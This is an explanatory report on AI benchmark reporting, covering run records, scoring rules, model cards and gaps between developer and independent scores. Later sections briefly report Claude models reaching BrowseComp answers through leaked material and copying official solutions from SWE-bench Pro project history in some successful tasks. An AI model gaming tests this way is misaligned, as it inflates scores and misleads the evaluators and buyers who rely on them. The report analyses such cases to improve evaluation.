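| HELM | Prompts, outputs and scores | The records can't always explain why an output is empty |
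| Epoch AI | Prompt, response and score | The published code may differ slightly from the code Epoch AI ran |
| SWE-bench | Submitted fixes and many agents' trajectories (step-by-step logs) | Some scaffolds remove crashed attempts before submission |

Burnell and colleagues cited HELM as evidence that sharing is feasible. Epoch AI followed in February 2025 by letting readers open each question in Inspect's log viewer, as *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains. Readers must first solve a CAPTCHA, which is meant to stop bots from copying the items into training data.

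Detailed records are still uncommon for agents. Masters and colleagues searched for public agent data to reanalyse and found that most releases contained only the final outputs.

### Rollout Cards

A rollout is one attempt by an agent at one task. Masters and colleagues propose publishing rollouts in a standard package, the rollout card, with three main parts:

- **The record** contains the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, files, timing and final status. If several agents worked together, it also shows which one acted and which steps depended on others. A crash appears as a change of status, so it can't simply vanish from the log.
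- **The list of reporting rules** names each procedure that turned the record into a published score, with its version and settings.
- **The drops manifest** lists what each score left out. It states which fields and rows the scoring code read, which attempts it excluded, and which details it merged.

For example, a scoring rule might read only an agent's rewards and final status. The manifest would then list timing as omitted, so anyone studying the agent's speed would know to go back to the record. ERGON, the team's own software, automatically logs which fields the scoring code reads, but the tester still has to declare losses that the software can't infer.

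The format records corrections as new entries rather than overwriting old ones, and checksums help readers detect later changes to the files. A tester can still publish only favourable attempts, and Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the cards do not prevent such selective reporting.

Researchers can also use existing records to answer questions that the original researchers never asked. In MAESTRO, a collection of multi-agent tests, the median failed attempt used 78,523 tokens and the median successful attempt used 11,586. Harder tasks may both require more tokens and lead to more failures, so this difference doesn't show that using more tokens causes failure.

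### The audit and the re-grading

As mentioned earlier, none of the 50 code repositories that Masters and colleagues audited reports failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Their ratings, based on the code as of April 2026, show what happens to the failures instead:

| Treatment of failures | Entries |
|---|---|
| Absorbed into the headline score in a way that can change it | 11 |
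| Dropped without a visible count | 31 |
| Logged somewhere, but not beside the score | 9 |
| Reported beside the score | 0 |

The entries add up to 51 because OpenAI's simple-evals treats failures differently in two parts of its code. If FastChat, the software behind MT-Bench, can't read the judge model's rating of an answer, it records −1 and then leaves that answer out of the average. If unreadable ratings are more common for one model's bad answers, that model's score rises.

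Masters and colleagues chose the repositories deliberately, so the result isn't an estimate for all evaluation software. They also examined code rather than published reports, and a careful tester could count the failures separately.

The team also collected 37 cases in which different reporting rules can lead to different success rates, costs or running times. In one, two tools counted 260,421 and 130,213 tokens for the same request because they treated cached text differently. But only five of the cases apply different rules to the same output, request or attempt. Many of the others compare separate runs or reports, where something besides the reporting rule may have changed.

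The re-grading experiment is stronger evidence because it kept the stored outputs fixed and changed only the scoring:

| Benchmark | Change in the scoring | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Different scoring code | 0.6 points |
| GPQA | Different way of extracting answers | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a judge model | 4.2 points |
| tau-bench | Check the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
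| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Count above-median results or only gold medals | 20.9 points |

They also found that the treatment of missing answers accounted for 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap between two GPT-4o entries on SWE-bench Verified.

On MLE-Bench, the same submissions had a success rate of 34.2% under the above-median rule and 13.3% under the gold-medal rule. Scoring above the median and winning a gold medal are clearly different achievements, so the gap misleads readers only if a report uses "success" without defining it. The tau-bench result is more worrying because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent completed the task, yet switching between them reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

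The effects were small on the two tests with simple answers and largest on two of the agent tests. The team used only archives that could be scored under at least two existing rules, so 20.9 points is the largest change in this sample and not a typical one.

### Every Eval Ever

A rollout card describes agents' attempts in depth, whereas Every Eval Ever is a common format for results from many sources. The EvalEval Coalition launched it in February 2026. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe five blocks of information:

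1. who produced the result and where it came from;
2. which model the tester used and how the tester accessed it;
3. the settings;
4. the scores, including whether higher or lower is better;
5. optionally, the results for each item.

The item results go in a companion file with one entry per line. Each entry can hold the prompt, output, reference answer and score, and has an identifier linking it to the overall result. The format distinguishes between single answers, conversations and agent runs. Entries for agent runs store the messages with the tool calls inside them. Converters translate logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, so testers don't have to fill in the format by hand.

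Batzner and colleagues used the format to compare HELM's published records with their own reruns of three models on 14 benchmarks. The item results revealed problems that averages could have hidden:

- On Entity-Matching, the original run and the rerun had used different questions. The team traced this to a change in row order in the data-processing software.
- On a synthetic reasoning test, HELM's official outputs for the Pythia model were empty and scored zero. In the rerun, the model produced text and scored slightly above zero.
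- On WikiFact, about 92% of the item scores matched, which fits ordinary random variation in the outputs.

By May 2026, the public database held more than 200,000 overall results for 22,235 models, but many of its records were incomplete. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers often give only totals. Over 98% of the results didn't identify the service or company that ran the model. The format allows these gaps because a stricter one would exclude most existing results.

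Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record, and conflicting results, such as LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores, stay side by side as valid entries. Tools such as Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards use the database as a source. The format currently only partly supports image and audio tests, human preference ratings and groups of agents.

### Reasons to withhold records

The most common objection to releasing benchmark logs is that they can leak test items into training data. This is a strong reason to protect a private benchmark, but a weak one if the questions are already public. Logs for public questions may still add correct answers or worked solutions to what is available.

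Publishing a log could do more harm than the evaluation prevents if it contains a working software exploit or detailed help with a biological weapon. It could also expose private information when test items come from patients or customers. Burnell and colleagues accept such reasons for withholding data, but note that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing data despite considerable privacy problems.

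Some developers don't return a model's full reasoning through the API, so outside testers can't publish it. A developer may also withhold it to keep competitors from training on it. Whoever publishes the record should mark missing reasoning as "not returned" or "withheld", because a blank field could suggest that the model didn't reason.

Storage is a weaker objection for most tests. Going by Masters and colleagues' releases, a thousand attempts would take about 1.8 megabytes on MMLU, 91 megabytes on tau-bench and 4 gigabytes on MAESTRO. Checking thousands of long logs for private or dangerous material is probably a bigger burden than storing them.

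Partial release can reduce these risks, but each method has a price:

| Method | Still possible | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Item numbers and scores only | Paired comparisons; subgroup analysis if labels are included | Finding broken items by reading them, checking for cheating, grading outputs again |
| Redaction | Analyses that don't need the removed text | Checks that depend on it |
| Gated access | Full analysis by approved researchers | Checks by everyone else |
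| Delayed release | Full analysis later | Checks before a purchase or a model's release |

Gating can block legitimate checks. Masters and colleagues couldn't inspect two datasets during their search because access was restricted. Testers who gate access therefore need to publish admission rules and set a deadline for deciding on requests. Delayed release works best when the tester names the date or event in advance, such as the benchmark's retirement, because otherwise the release may never happen.

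When a release is partial, rollout cards list the omitted fields or rows, the reason for the omission, and whether the remaining record is complete, redacted, gated or only a summary. This lets readers distinguish a deliberate omission from a missing log.

Even when a test contains sensitive text, the tester can almost always publish an anonymous number, a score and a completion status for each item. Readers could then make paired comparisons and see how many attempts crashed. If the items are public and harmless, the tester should publish the full prompts and outputs too. For private or hazardous tests, an independent reviewer should get the complete record before anyone relies on the score.

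## Reading the results in a developer's model card

When a company releases a model, most people learn its scores from the launch post, some look in the model card, and few open a run record. The scores in the post and the card are largely self-reported, and the developer chooses which tests to show and how much to explain.

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as a short form with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. "Factors" are things that might change performance, such as a person's skin type or the camera used, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by factor.

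This form suits a model with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs, but a general language model has many uses, and its developer may report dozens of benchmarks. OpenAI published a much longer "system card" for GPT-4 in 2023, and other developers now publish them too. Much of a system card concerns safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, starts its summary of test results with the evaluations required by the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The benchmark scores that customers compare usually also appear in a launch post, with less explanation.

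### Where to find the setup

Developers may describe the setup behind a score in several places. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra has 17 numbered footnotes and a general note under its tables. Anthropic put some details for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, in an appendix to the system card. Google gave few details with Gemini 2.5 but has published a separate methods document with later releases.

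Scores for rival models need the most care, because a single launch post can take them from several sources. These are the Claude scores in OpenAI's post:

| Benchmark | What OpenAI discloses about the Claude scores |
|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | The benchmark's authors ran Claude with the official settings |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI ran Claude itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader |
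| BenchCAD (technical design) | The scores reflect three changes to the test, described in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 |
| ExploitGym (software exploits) | The scores labelled "Fable" come from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards |
| GPQA Diamond | Nothing specific |

On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI rejected the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic had used for Fable 5.1, but on BenchCAD it accepted scores from a modified test. The post doesn't explain why it treated them differently, though there may be good reasons. To find out what the BenchCAD changes were, readers have to look in a competitor's system card.

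### How methods change between releases

A benchmark's name can stay the same while the developer's method changes. SWE-bench Verified is a useful example because all three companies reported it for years:

| Developer | Model | Disclosed setup |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 tasks; command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | All 500 tasks; no planning tool; reasoning off |
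| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently as for Claude 4; mean of 5 runs |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on; mean of 25 runs |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort; mean of 5 runs |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 477 tasks; mean of 4 runs |
| Google | Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks; command line, file tool and submit tool; mean of 10 runs |

The Opus 4.6 card lists scores for several models side by side, but only two of those models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, had the same setup.

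Some of these differences matter much more than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 400, the standard error from run-to-run variation is 0.45 points with 5 runs and 0.2 points with 25. Leaving out tasks can bias the score, and the bias could be larger for OpenAI's 477-task subset than for Anthropic's 489 tasks. Turning on reasoning or changing the tools changes the system being tested, and no calculation can correct for that.

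The number of answers also matters a lot when the developer takes a majority vote instead of an average. On the AIME mathematics competition, OpenAI used a vote over 64 answers for o1 and over 8 for o3. If a model answered each question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gave the same wrong answer, its expected score would be 60% without voting, 71% with 8 votes and about 95% with 64. By GPT-5, OpenAI had apparently dropped the voting and added tools, and it warned in a footnote against directly comparing scores with and without tools.

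Developers have understandable reasons for such changes:

- Some tasks don't run on the company's own infrastructure.
- A team may plan ten runs, lose three to a server fault just before a launch and report five rather than delay the release.
- Newer models may be trained to work with particular tools, so the old setup would underrate them.
- The old conditions may be unrealistic, which is the reason OpenAI gives for changing two settings on ARC-AGI-3.

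None of these reasons prevents a developer from explaining the change. The developer could also run its previous model with the new method, as METR did when it changed harnesses.

Cards can change after publication, so the changelog at the front is worth reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave a limit of one million tokens for one test. Six days later, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally showed scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1 and stated that Anthropic had trained only on the public training set. The training data had also included public test items, so Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced the scores with results on a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

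A correction can also introduce an inconsistency if it treats two scores differently. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered two scores on BrowseComp, a web research test, after finding that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. For the single-agent score, Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong, lowering it from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, it found 11 such answers, blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. The model still answered eight correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. These changes suggest that each problem is worth about 0.08 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers as wrong, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.9%, and its lead over the single-agent score would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

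### Which benchmarks developers choose to show

Even when a score is perfectly documented, readers may have nothing to compare it with. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark in the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the tenth most common, a translated version of MMLU, in 24.5%.

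These figures probably overstate the problem for someone comparing two chatbots. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and nobody would expect a video model and a coding model to share a benchmark. The 63.2% is also a percentage of benchmarks rather than of published scores, so a benchmark shown once has the same weight as AIME, which supplies far more of the scores people compare. And because the study excludes model cards, some of the "missing" results may be published there.

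The labels are also inconsistent. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others filed it under "reasoning", and xAI once used it as evidence of "cost-efficient intelligence". GPQA Diamond, which Baack and colleagues classify as a general knowledge test, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. A buyer therefore needs to check what questions a test contains before deciding whether its score is relevant.

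Baack and colleagues argue that criticism of a benchmark has little effect on its popularity. In July 2025, a review found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the benchmark came after that review. Developers kept using the benchmark, but they did not necessarily ignore the criticism, because the benchmark was new in 2025 and its use would have been growing anyway. Without the review, its use might have grown faster.

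They also found no safety benchmark in any of the 2025 announcements. That has changed at least at OpenAI, whose Astra post includes a table of six alignment results. But four of the six come from tests labelled "internal", and only one includes scores for rival models, so outsiders can do little with them.

Developers also report tests on which a competitor's model scores higher. In OpenAI's post, Astra scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's table for the newer Fable 5.2 shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%. Such results make a table more credible, though readers still can't see which tests the developer left out.

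### What the transparency index adds

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models, using 100 indicators. Seven of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

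Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that transparency index scores fell overall in 2025. The 2025 edition also added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter, so part of the drop may come from the new criteria. Like SWE-bench Verified, the index kept its name but changed its method. To separate the two effects, someone would have to score the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules.

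The index is useful for judging a company's general habits, but its total is a poor guide to whether a particular benchmark score is well documented. The total also covers subjects such as how the company acquired its data and how people use its models, so a company could gain points on those without reporting how many runs any of its scores are based on. The individual indicators on evaluations are a better guide. It also helps to check which model the index assessed, since the 2025 edition covers o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all of which have since been replaced.

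### Reading a score step by step

Five checks will catch most of the problems described above.

1. **Identify the tested system.** Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but R&D World (2026) lists 84.3% for Fable and 88.0% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When Fable's safety classifier fires, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over in the middle of the task. A customer who can buy only Fable should use the lower score.

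2. **Find the denominator.** If the developer doesn't give the number of items, the percentages may reveal it. FrontierMath Tier 4 v2 has 43 problems, but no whole number out of 43 gives Astra's 97.6%, Fable 5.1's 87.8% or Opus 5's 73.2%. All three match 40, 36 and 30 out of 41. The scores therefore probably leave out two problems, and each remaining problem is worth 2.4 points. (Sol's 83.0% doesn't quite fit, since 34 out of 41 is 82.9%.)

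3. **Find out how the developer combined the results.** On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI's tables give the highest score at any reasoning effort, but Artificial Analysis lists "medium" as OpenAI's default for Astra. Customers who never change the setting may get weaker results. Picking the highest score also adds a little luck. If all six effort levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the highest would be about 1.3 points too high on average.

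4. **Check whether rivals ran under the same conditions.** This means comparing the tools, time limits, safeguards and graders, and finding out who ran each test. Two models from the same developer are often easier to compare than models from different companies, but only if the developer reran the older one.

5. **List what is missing.** Common gaps are the number of runs, the token budget, the treatment of failed runs and the interval around the score. The developer may have put these in the system card or a methods document, so it's worth checking there before calling them undisclosed.

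Much can remain unclear after these checks, as it does with OpenAI's ExploitGym results. The launch post gives 42.4% for Astra, 30.3% for Sol and 30.4% for Mythos, which it labels "Fable 5.1". Astra ran without its production safeguards, whereas the public version refuses to write exploits. OpenAI also removed the six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol, though it says this made little difference. The post doesn't say whether the Claude models had the limit, how many tasks there were or how many runs the scores are based on.

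The results support the claim that Astra without safeguards writes exploits more successfully than Sol, since OpenAI removed the time limit for both. They are weaker evidence that Astra is better than Mythos, because the conditions may have differed. They also don't show what an ordinary customer could do with Astra.

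## Explaining a gap between a developer's score and an independent one

A score in a developer's launch post is easier to trust if someone else has measured it too. When the two scores differ, readers can't tell why from the size of the gap alone, and sometimes the independent evaluator is the one who made the mistake.

### Scores that agree

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for eight models, the best it had tested from each developer. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

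| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Standard error | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
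| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation seems rare. Only seven of the published scores are self-reported, because the score for Mistral's model came from an outside test that Mistral endorsed.

The test can rule out only large exaggerations. GPT-5's standard error is 2.2 points, so the test would not detect a gap below about 4.3 points, or eight questions. For Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, the threshold is 6.3 points. If every developer had added another two points to its score, all of them would still have passed.

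Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favor. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that self-reported scores tend to be slightly higher, which could just as well come from better settings as from exaggeration. Both sides used the same 198 questions, so comparing the answers question by question would detect much smaller gaps.

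The comparison also covers only one model per developer, on a test that needs no tools. Gaps can be large even on other multiple-choice tests. For Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, Masters and colleagues list a gap of about 18.5 points between Meta's score and the one on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Meta had let the model reason before answering. The gap they list for Qwen2.5-72B on the same test is about 22 points.

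Agent tests sometimes match as well. The table below sets developers' scores on SWE-bench Verified, as collected by Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, beside the results that Vals AI got with one simple scaffold:

| Model | Developer | Vals AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% | +5.6 |
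| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 79.6% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 80.4% | 68.8% | +11.6 |
| Inkling Small | 80.2% | 82.2% | −2.0 |

The exact ties for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 involve some luck, because repeated runs usually differ by at least a few tasks. The tie for Opus 4.8 also depends on the scaffold, since the model scored 85.8% when Vals AI ran it in Anthropic's Claude Code. CafeF's *Khi điểm số AI không còn nói lên tất cả* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, reports a third exact tie, at 97% for Claude Opus 5, but Morph found no developer score for that model.

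A developer's score and an independent one can match and still both overstate a model's ability. Fable 5 failed only 25 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit found about 82 tasks whose tests reject some correct solutions, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 or so of those. Its solutions may have been correct ones that the flawed tests accept, but it may also have seen the expected solutions in training, which would inflate its score no matter who ran the evaluation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated.

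### Finding the cause of a gap

It saves work to compare the two results in this order:

1. Did both testers run the same model, including the snapshot and reasoning level?
2. Did they use the same items, from the same version of the benchmark?
3. Did they use the same scaffold, tools and prompts?
4. Did they allow the same tokens, time and attempts?
5. Did they use the same reporting rule, especially for missing answers?
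6. Could chance explain what is left?

Reading the documentation is often enough to answer the first two questions. If the models differ, there is no point in going further. Re-scoring stored outputs can answer the fifth question without a new run. The third and fourth usually require new runs that change one thing at a time.

Masters and colleagues reconciled a 15.6-point gap between two public results for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. Neither result is a developer's score for its own model, but the same method applies to a gap between a developer's score and an independent one. Both submissions used the 13 May 2024 snapshot and the same 500 tasks, so neither the model nor the tasks can explain the gap.

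The scaffolds were different. One submission used SWE-agent, in which the model decides its own steps, and the other used Agentless, which leads the model through a fixed sequence. SWE-agent submitted no patch (a proposed change to the code) for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. With 116 and 194 solved tasks, the reporting rule changes the scores as follows:

| Treatment of missing patches | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
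|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Left out | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 |
| Successes | 166/500 = 33.2% | 198/500 = 39.6% | 6.4 |

The first two rows give the 2.3 points that Masters and colleagues attribute to the reporting rule. The third row is an extreme case, but it shows that missing patches can't account for the whole gap, however they are counted. The 2.3 points also aren't purely a result of how attempts are counted. If SWE-agent ran out of money on a task, the missing patch is a result of its budget, whereas a server crash is not evidence about the agent. In their audit, Masters and colleagues found that SWE-agent's code, as of April 2026, removes both kinds of attempt from the submission file.

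Chance is a poor explanation for the remaining 13.3 points, because the standard error of the gap would be only about 3.5 points even if the two agents had never solved the same task. Run-to-run variation could account for some of those points, but most of them probably come from the scaffold and the budget. Separating those two effects would require running both scaffolds again with the same budget.

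### Four disputed scores

In December 2024, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen said that o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark where other models scored below 2%. After o3's release in April 2025, Epoch AI measured its score at around 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

Almost everything on the list above may have differed. Chen had specified "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did a lot of computing per problem. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat. Epoch AI used a later edition of the benchmark, with 290 problems instead of 180, and noted OpenAI may have had a stronger scaffold. Nobody has published runs that test these differences separately.

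Tools and the number of attempts can affect a model's score. According to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, o3-mini, a smaller model, scored 20% with eight tries per problem and 32% with a Python tool.

OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch AI's, so the company had not hidden the weaker result. But people who remembered only "25%" had reason to expect more from the product than it delivered. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this. Readers needed to know about the funding to judge how independent the test was, though it doesn't explain the gap.

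OpenAI reported a score of 76.3% for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI got 68%, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its servers, but even if GPT-5.1 had solved all 16, its score on the full 500 would have been only 69%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap would be almost three standard errors even if the two scores came from unrelated sets of tasks.

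The remaining possible explanations are the scaffold, the budget and the reasoning level. Vals AI got 69.8% with its own simple scaffold, which is consistent with OpenAI's setup suiting the model better. But Vals AI also uses each provider's default settings, so OpenAI could have scored higher by using a higher reasoning level. The evidence is therefore not enough to attribute the gap to the scaffold alone, as the blog post does.

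CafeF's comparison of scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro shows a 10-point gap because it uses scores from two different models. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8. CafeF contrasts this with 59.1% on the standardised leaderboard run by Scale AI, the company that made the benchmark. But Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 59.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and has no entry for Opus 4.8.

Other models do have both a developer's score and one from Scale:

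| Model | Developer | Scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.4% | 41.0% | +15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.1% | −1.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0 |

The gap for GPT-5.2 Codex is well outside Scale's 3.6-point margin of error. Scale ran that model in an older scaffold than the one it used for GPT-5.4, which may explain why only one of OpenAI's two scores looks high. The match for Muse Spark 1.1 could be a single measurement that appears in both lists. It's worth checking that two parties ran the test before counting a match as confirmation.

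Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking there for Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on the site was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one Meta released. Meta's launch post mentioned this in small print. The released version ranked much lower when the site added it.

Rumours also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this publicly. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

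The two statements can both be true, because a company can avoid training on test questions and still choose whichever version of a model scores highest on each test. LeCun's position makes his account worth taking seriously, but he didn't lead the Llama 4 team, and we can't establish from an interview which version produced which score. Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Maverick, at least, was within the margin of error of Epoch AI's.

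### When the independent score is wrong

An outside tester usually has less time to spend on each model than its developer, so weak elicitation is a common risk. Scale's results for the same models changed dramatically as its setup improved:

| Model | Early board | Later runs | Current board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 36.3% (high effort) | 41.8% (high effort) |

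The early scores come from Scale AI, and the later ones come from its *SWE-Bench Pro* page, which specifies unlimited cost and up to 250 turns. Scale Labs notes that some runs on its board had a cost cap and a 50-turn limit. If the early runs had those limits, the limits would explain much of Sonnet 4's 25-point rise, though Scale doesn't confirm this. Someone who compared Anthropic's claims with the early score might have accused the company of exaggerating, even though the independent test had underestimated the model.

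In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified test, and it reports that scores improved significantly. It gave the upgraded test a new version number and shows only the new results by default. It is unclear from the blog post whether GPT-5.1's score of 68% came before or after the upgrade.

Faulty software can also lower an independent score. Morph describes a reported bug in Scale's code for running SWE-bench Pro on a local machine. If a task's tests took longer than 60 seconds, the connection could time out, and the software recorded the task as unsolved without showing an error. A faulty host can also lower an open model's score, as Epoch AI's tests of GLM-4.6 showed.

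Other faults raise the score. The containers for SWE-bench Pro included each project's full history, where an agent could look up the official solution. CafeF reports that the company Datacurve found Claude Opus 4.6 had done this in about 25% of its successes and Opus 4.7 in 18%. If a quarter of the successes behind Opus 4.6's 51.9% on Scale's leaderboard were copied, and the model could have solved none of those tasks without copying, its score would drop to 39%. Scale hasn't published which build of the scaffold it used, so the effect could be from zero to 13 points. A fault like this could also make an independent score appear to confirm a developer's inflated one.

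### Research claims that shrink

In research papers, the disputed number is often an improvement rather than a score. A team tests a model before and after training it with a new method, and reports the difference. If the "before" score is too low, the gain looks too large even when the "after" score is accurate.

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) looked at seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. It found that the papers gave the models lower scores before this training than the models' developers or standardised tests had reported. In several cases, the original model, when tested properly, did at least as well as the trained one.

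In a hypothetical example, a model solves 60% of a set of math problems but writes a third of its answers in a format the harness can't read, so it scores 40%. After training, it solves 62% and formats every answer correctly. The paper reports a gain of 22 points, but the model's success rate on the problems themselves rose by only 2. A clearer prompt or a few solved examples might have produced the other 20 points.

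In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested several methods under common conditions. Gains from reinforcement learning were mostly modest and far below the original claims, and they were especially unreliable on small tests such as AIME 2024. Training on worked solutions gave more consistent gains, so the retest didn't simply lower every result.

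Finding the cause of an improvement requires the same care. Masters and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that corrected how a common training method averages over answers of different lengths. The paper's model beat two others on AIME 2024 by 7.3 and 15.7 points, and Masters and colleagues credit the correction alone. But other teams had trained those two models, so further differences in training may have contributed. A fair test would train the same model with and without the correction and compare several runs of each.

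These failed replications cover particular models and tests, so they don't show that reinforcement learning is ineffective. But they give readers a reason to check the model's starting score, before reinforcement learning, first. If the model's developer or an independent tester reports a much higher starting score, the claimed gain needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

### Error, different setup or misrepresentation

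People often treat a gap as evidence of dishonesty, but each explanation needs its own evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Error | A specific fault in the code, data or report, and a score that changes when someone fixes it |
| Difference in setup | A record of both setups, ideally with a run showing that the difference moves the score |
| Misrepresentation | A statement that contradicts what the developer did or leaves out something essential, and signs that the developer knew |

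Comparing 69.2% with 59.1% was the commentators' error, not Anthropic's. The o3 gap is best described as a difference in setup that OpenAI partly disclosed. GPT-5.1's gap is probably of the same kind, but the case would be much stronger if an outside tester ran the model in OpenAI's setup.

Llama 4 comes closest to misrepresentation. Meta disclosed that it had used an experimental version, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide this, but it advertised a ranking earned by a model that people couldn't download. If LeCun is right that the team picked a different version for each benchmark, a table presenting the scores as one model's results would be misleading even if every score was genuine. Meta could settle the question by publishing the exact version behind each score and the run records.

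A developer's intent is hard to prove from outside, and a buyer usually doesn't need to prove it. If the developer can't or won't identify the tested version and its settings, the buyer can rely on the independent score, provided the independent tester has documented its own setup.

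## Having a reported score verified

Even when a developer publishes every setting and run record, readers have to trust that the records are genuine and complete. Verification means that someone other than the developer checks the score. The simplest checks show only that the score follows from the records, while more demanding ones can show which model ran, whether it had seen the test items, or what the developer left out.

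### Re-scoring the submitted logs

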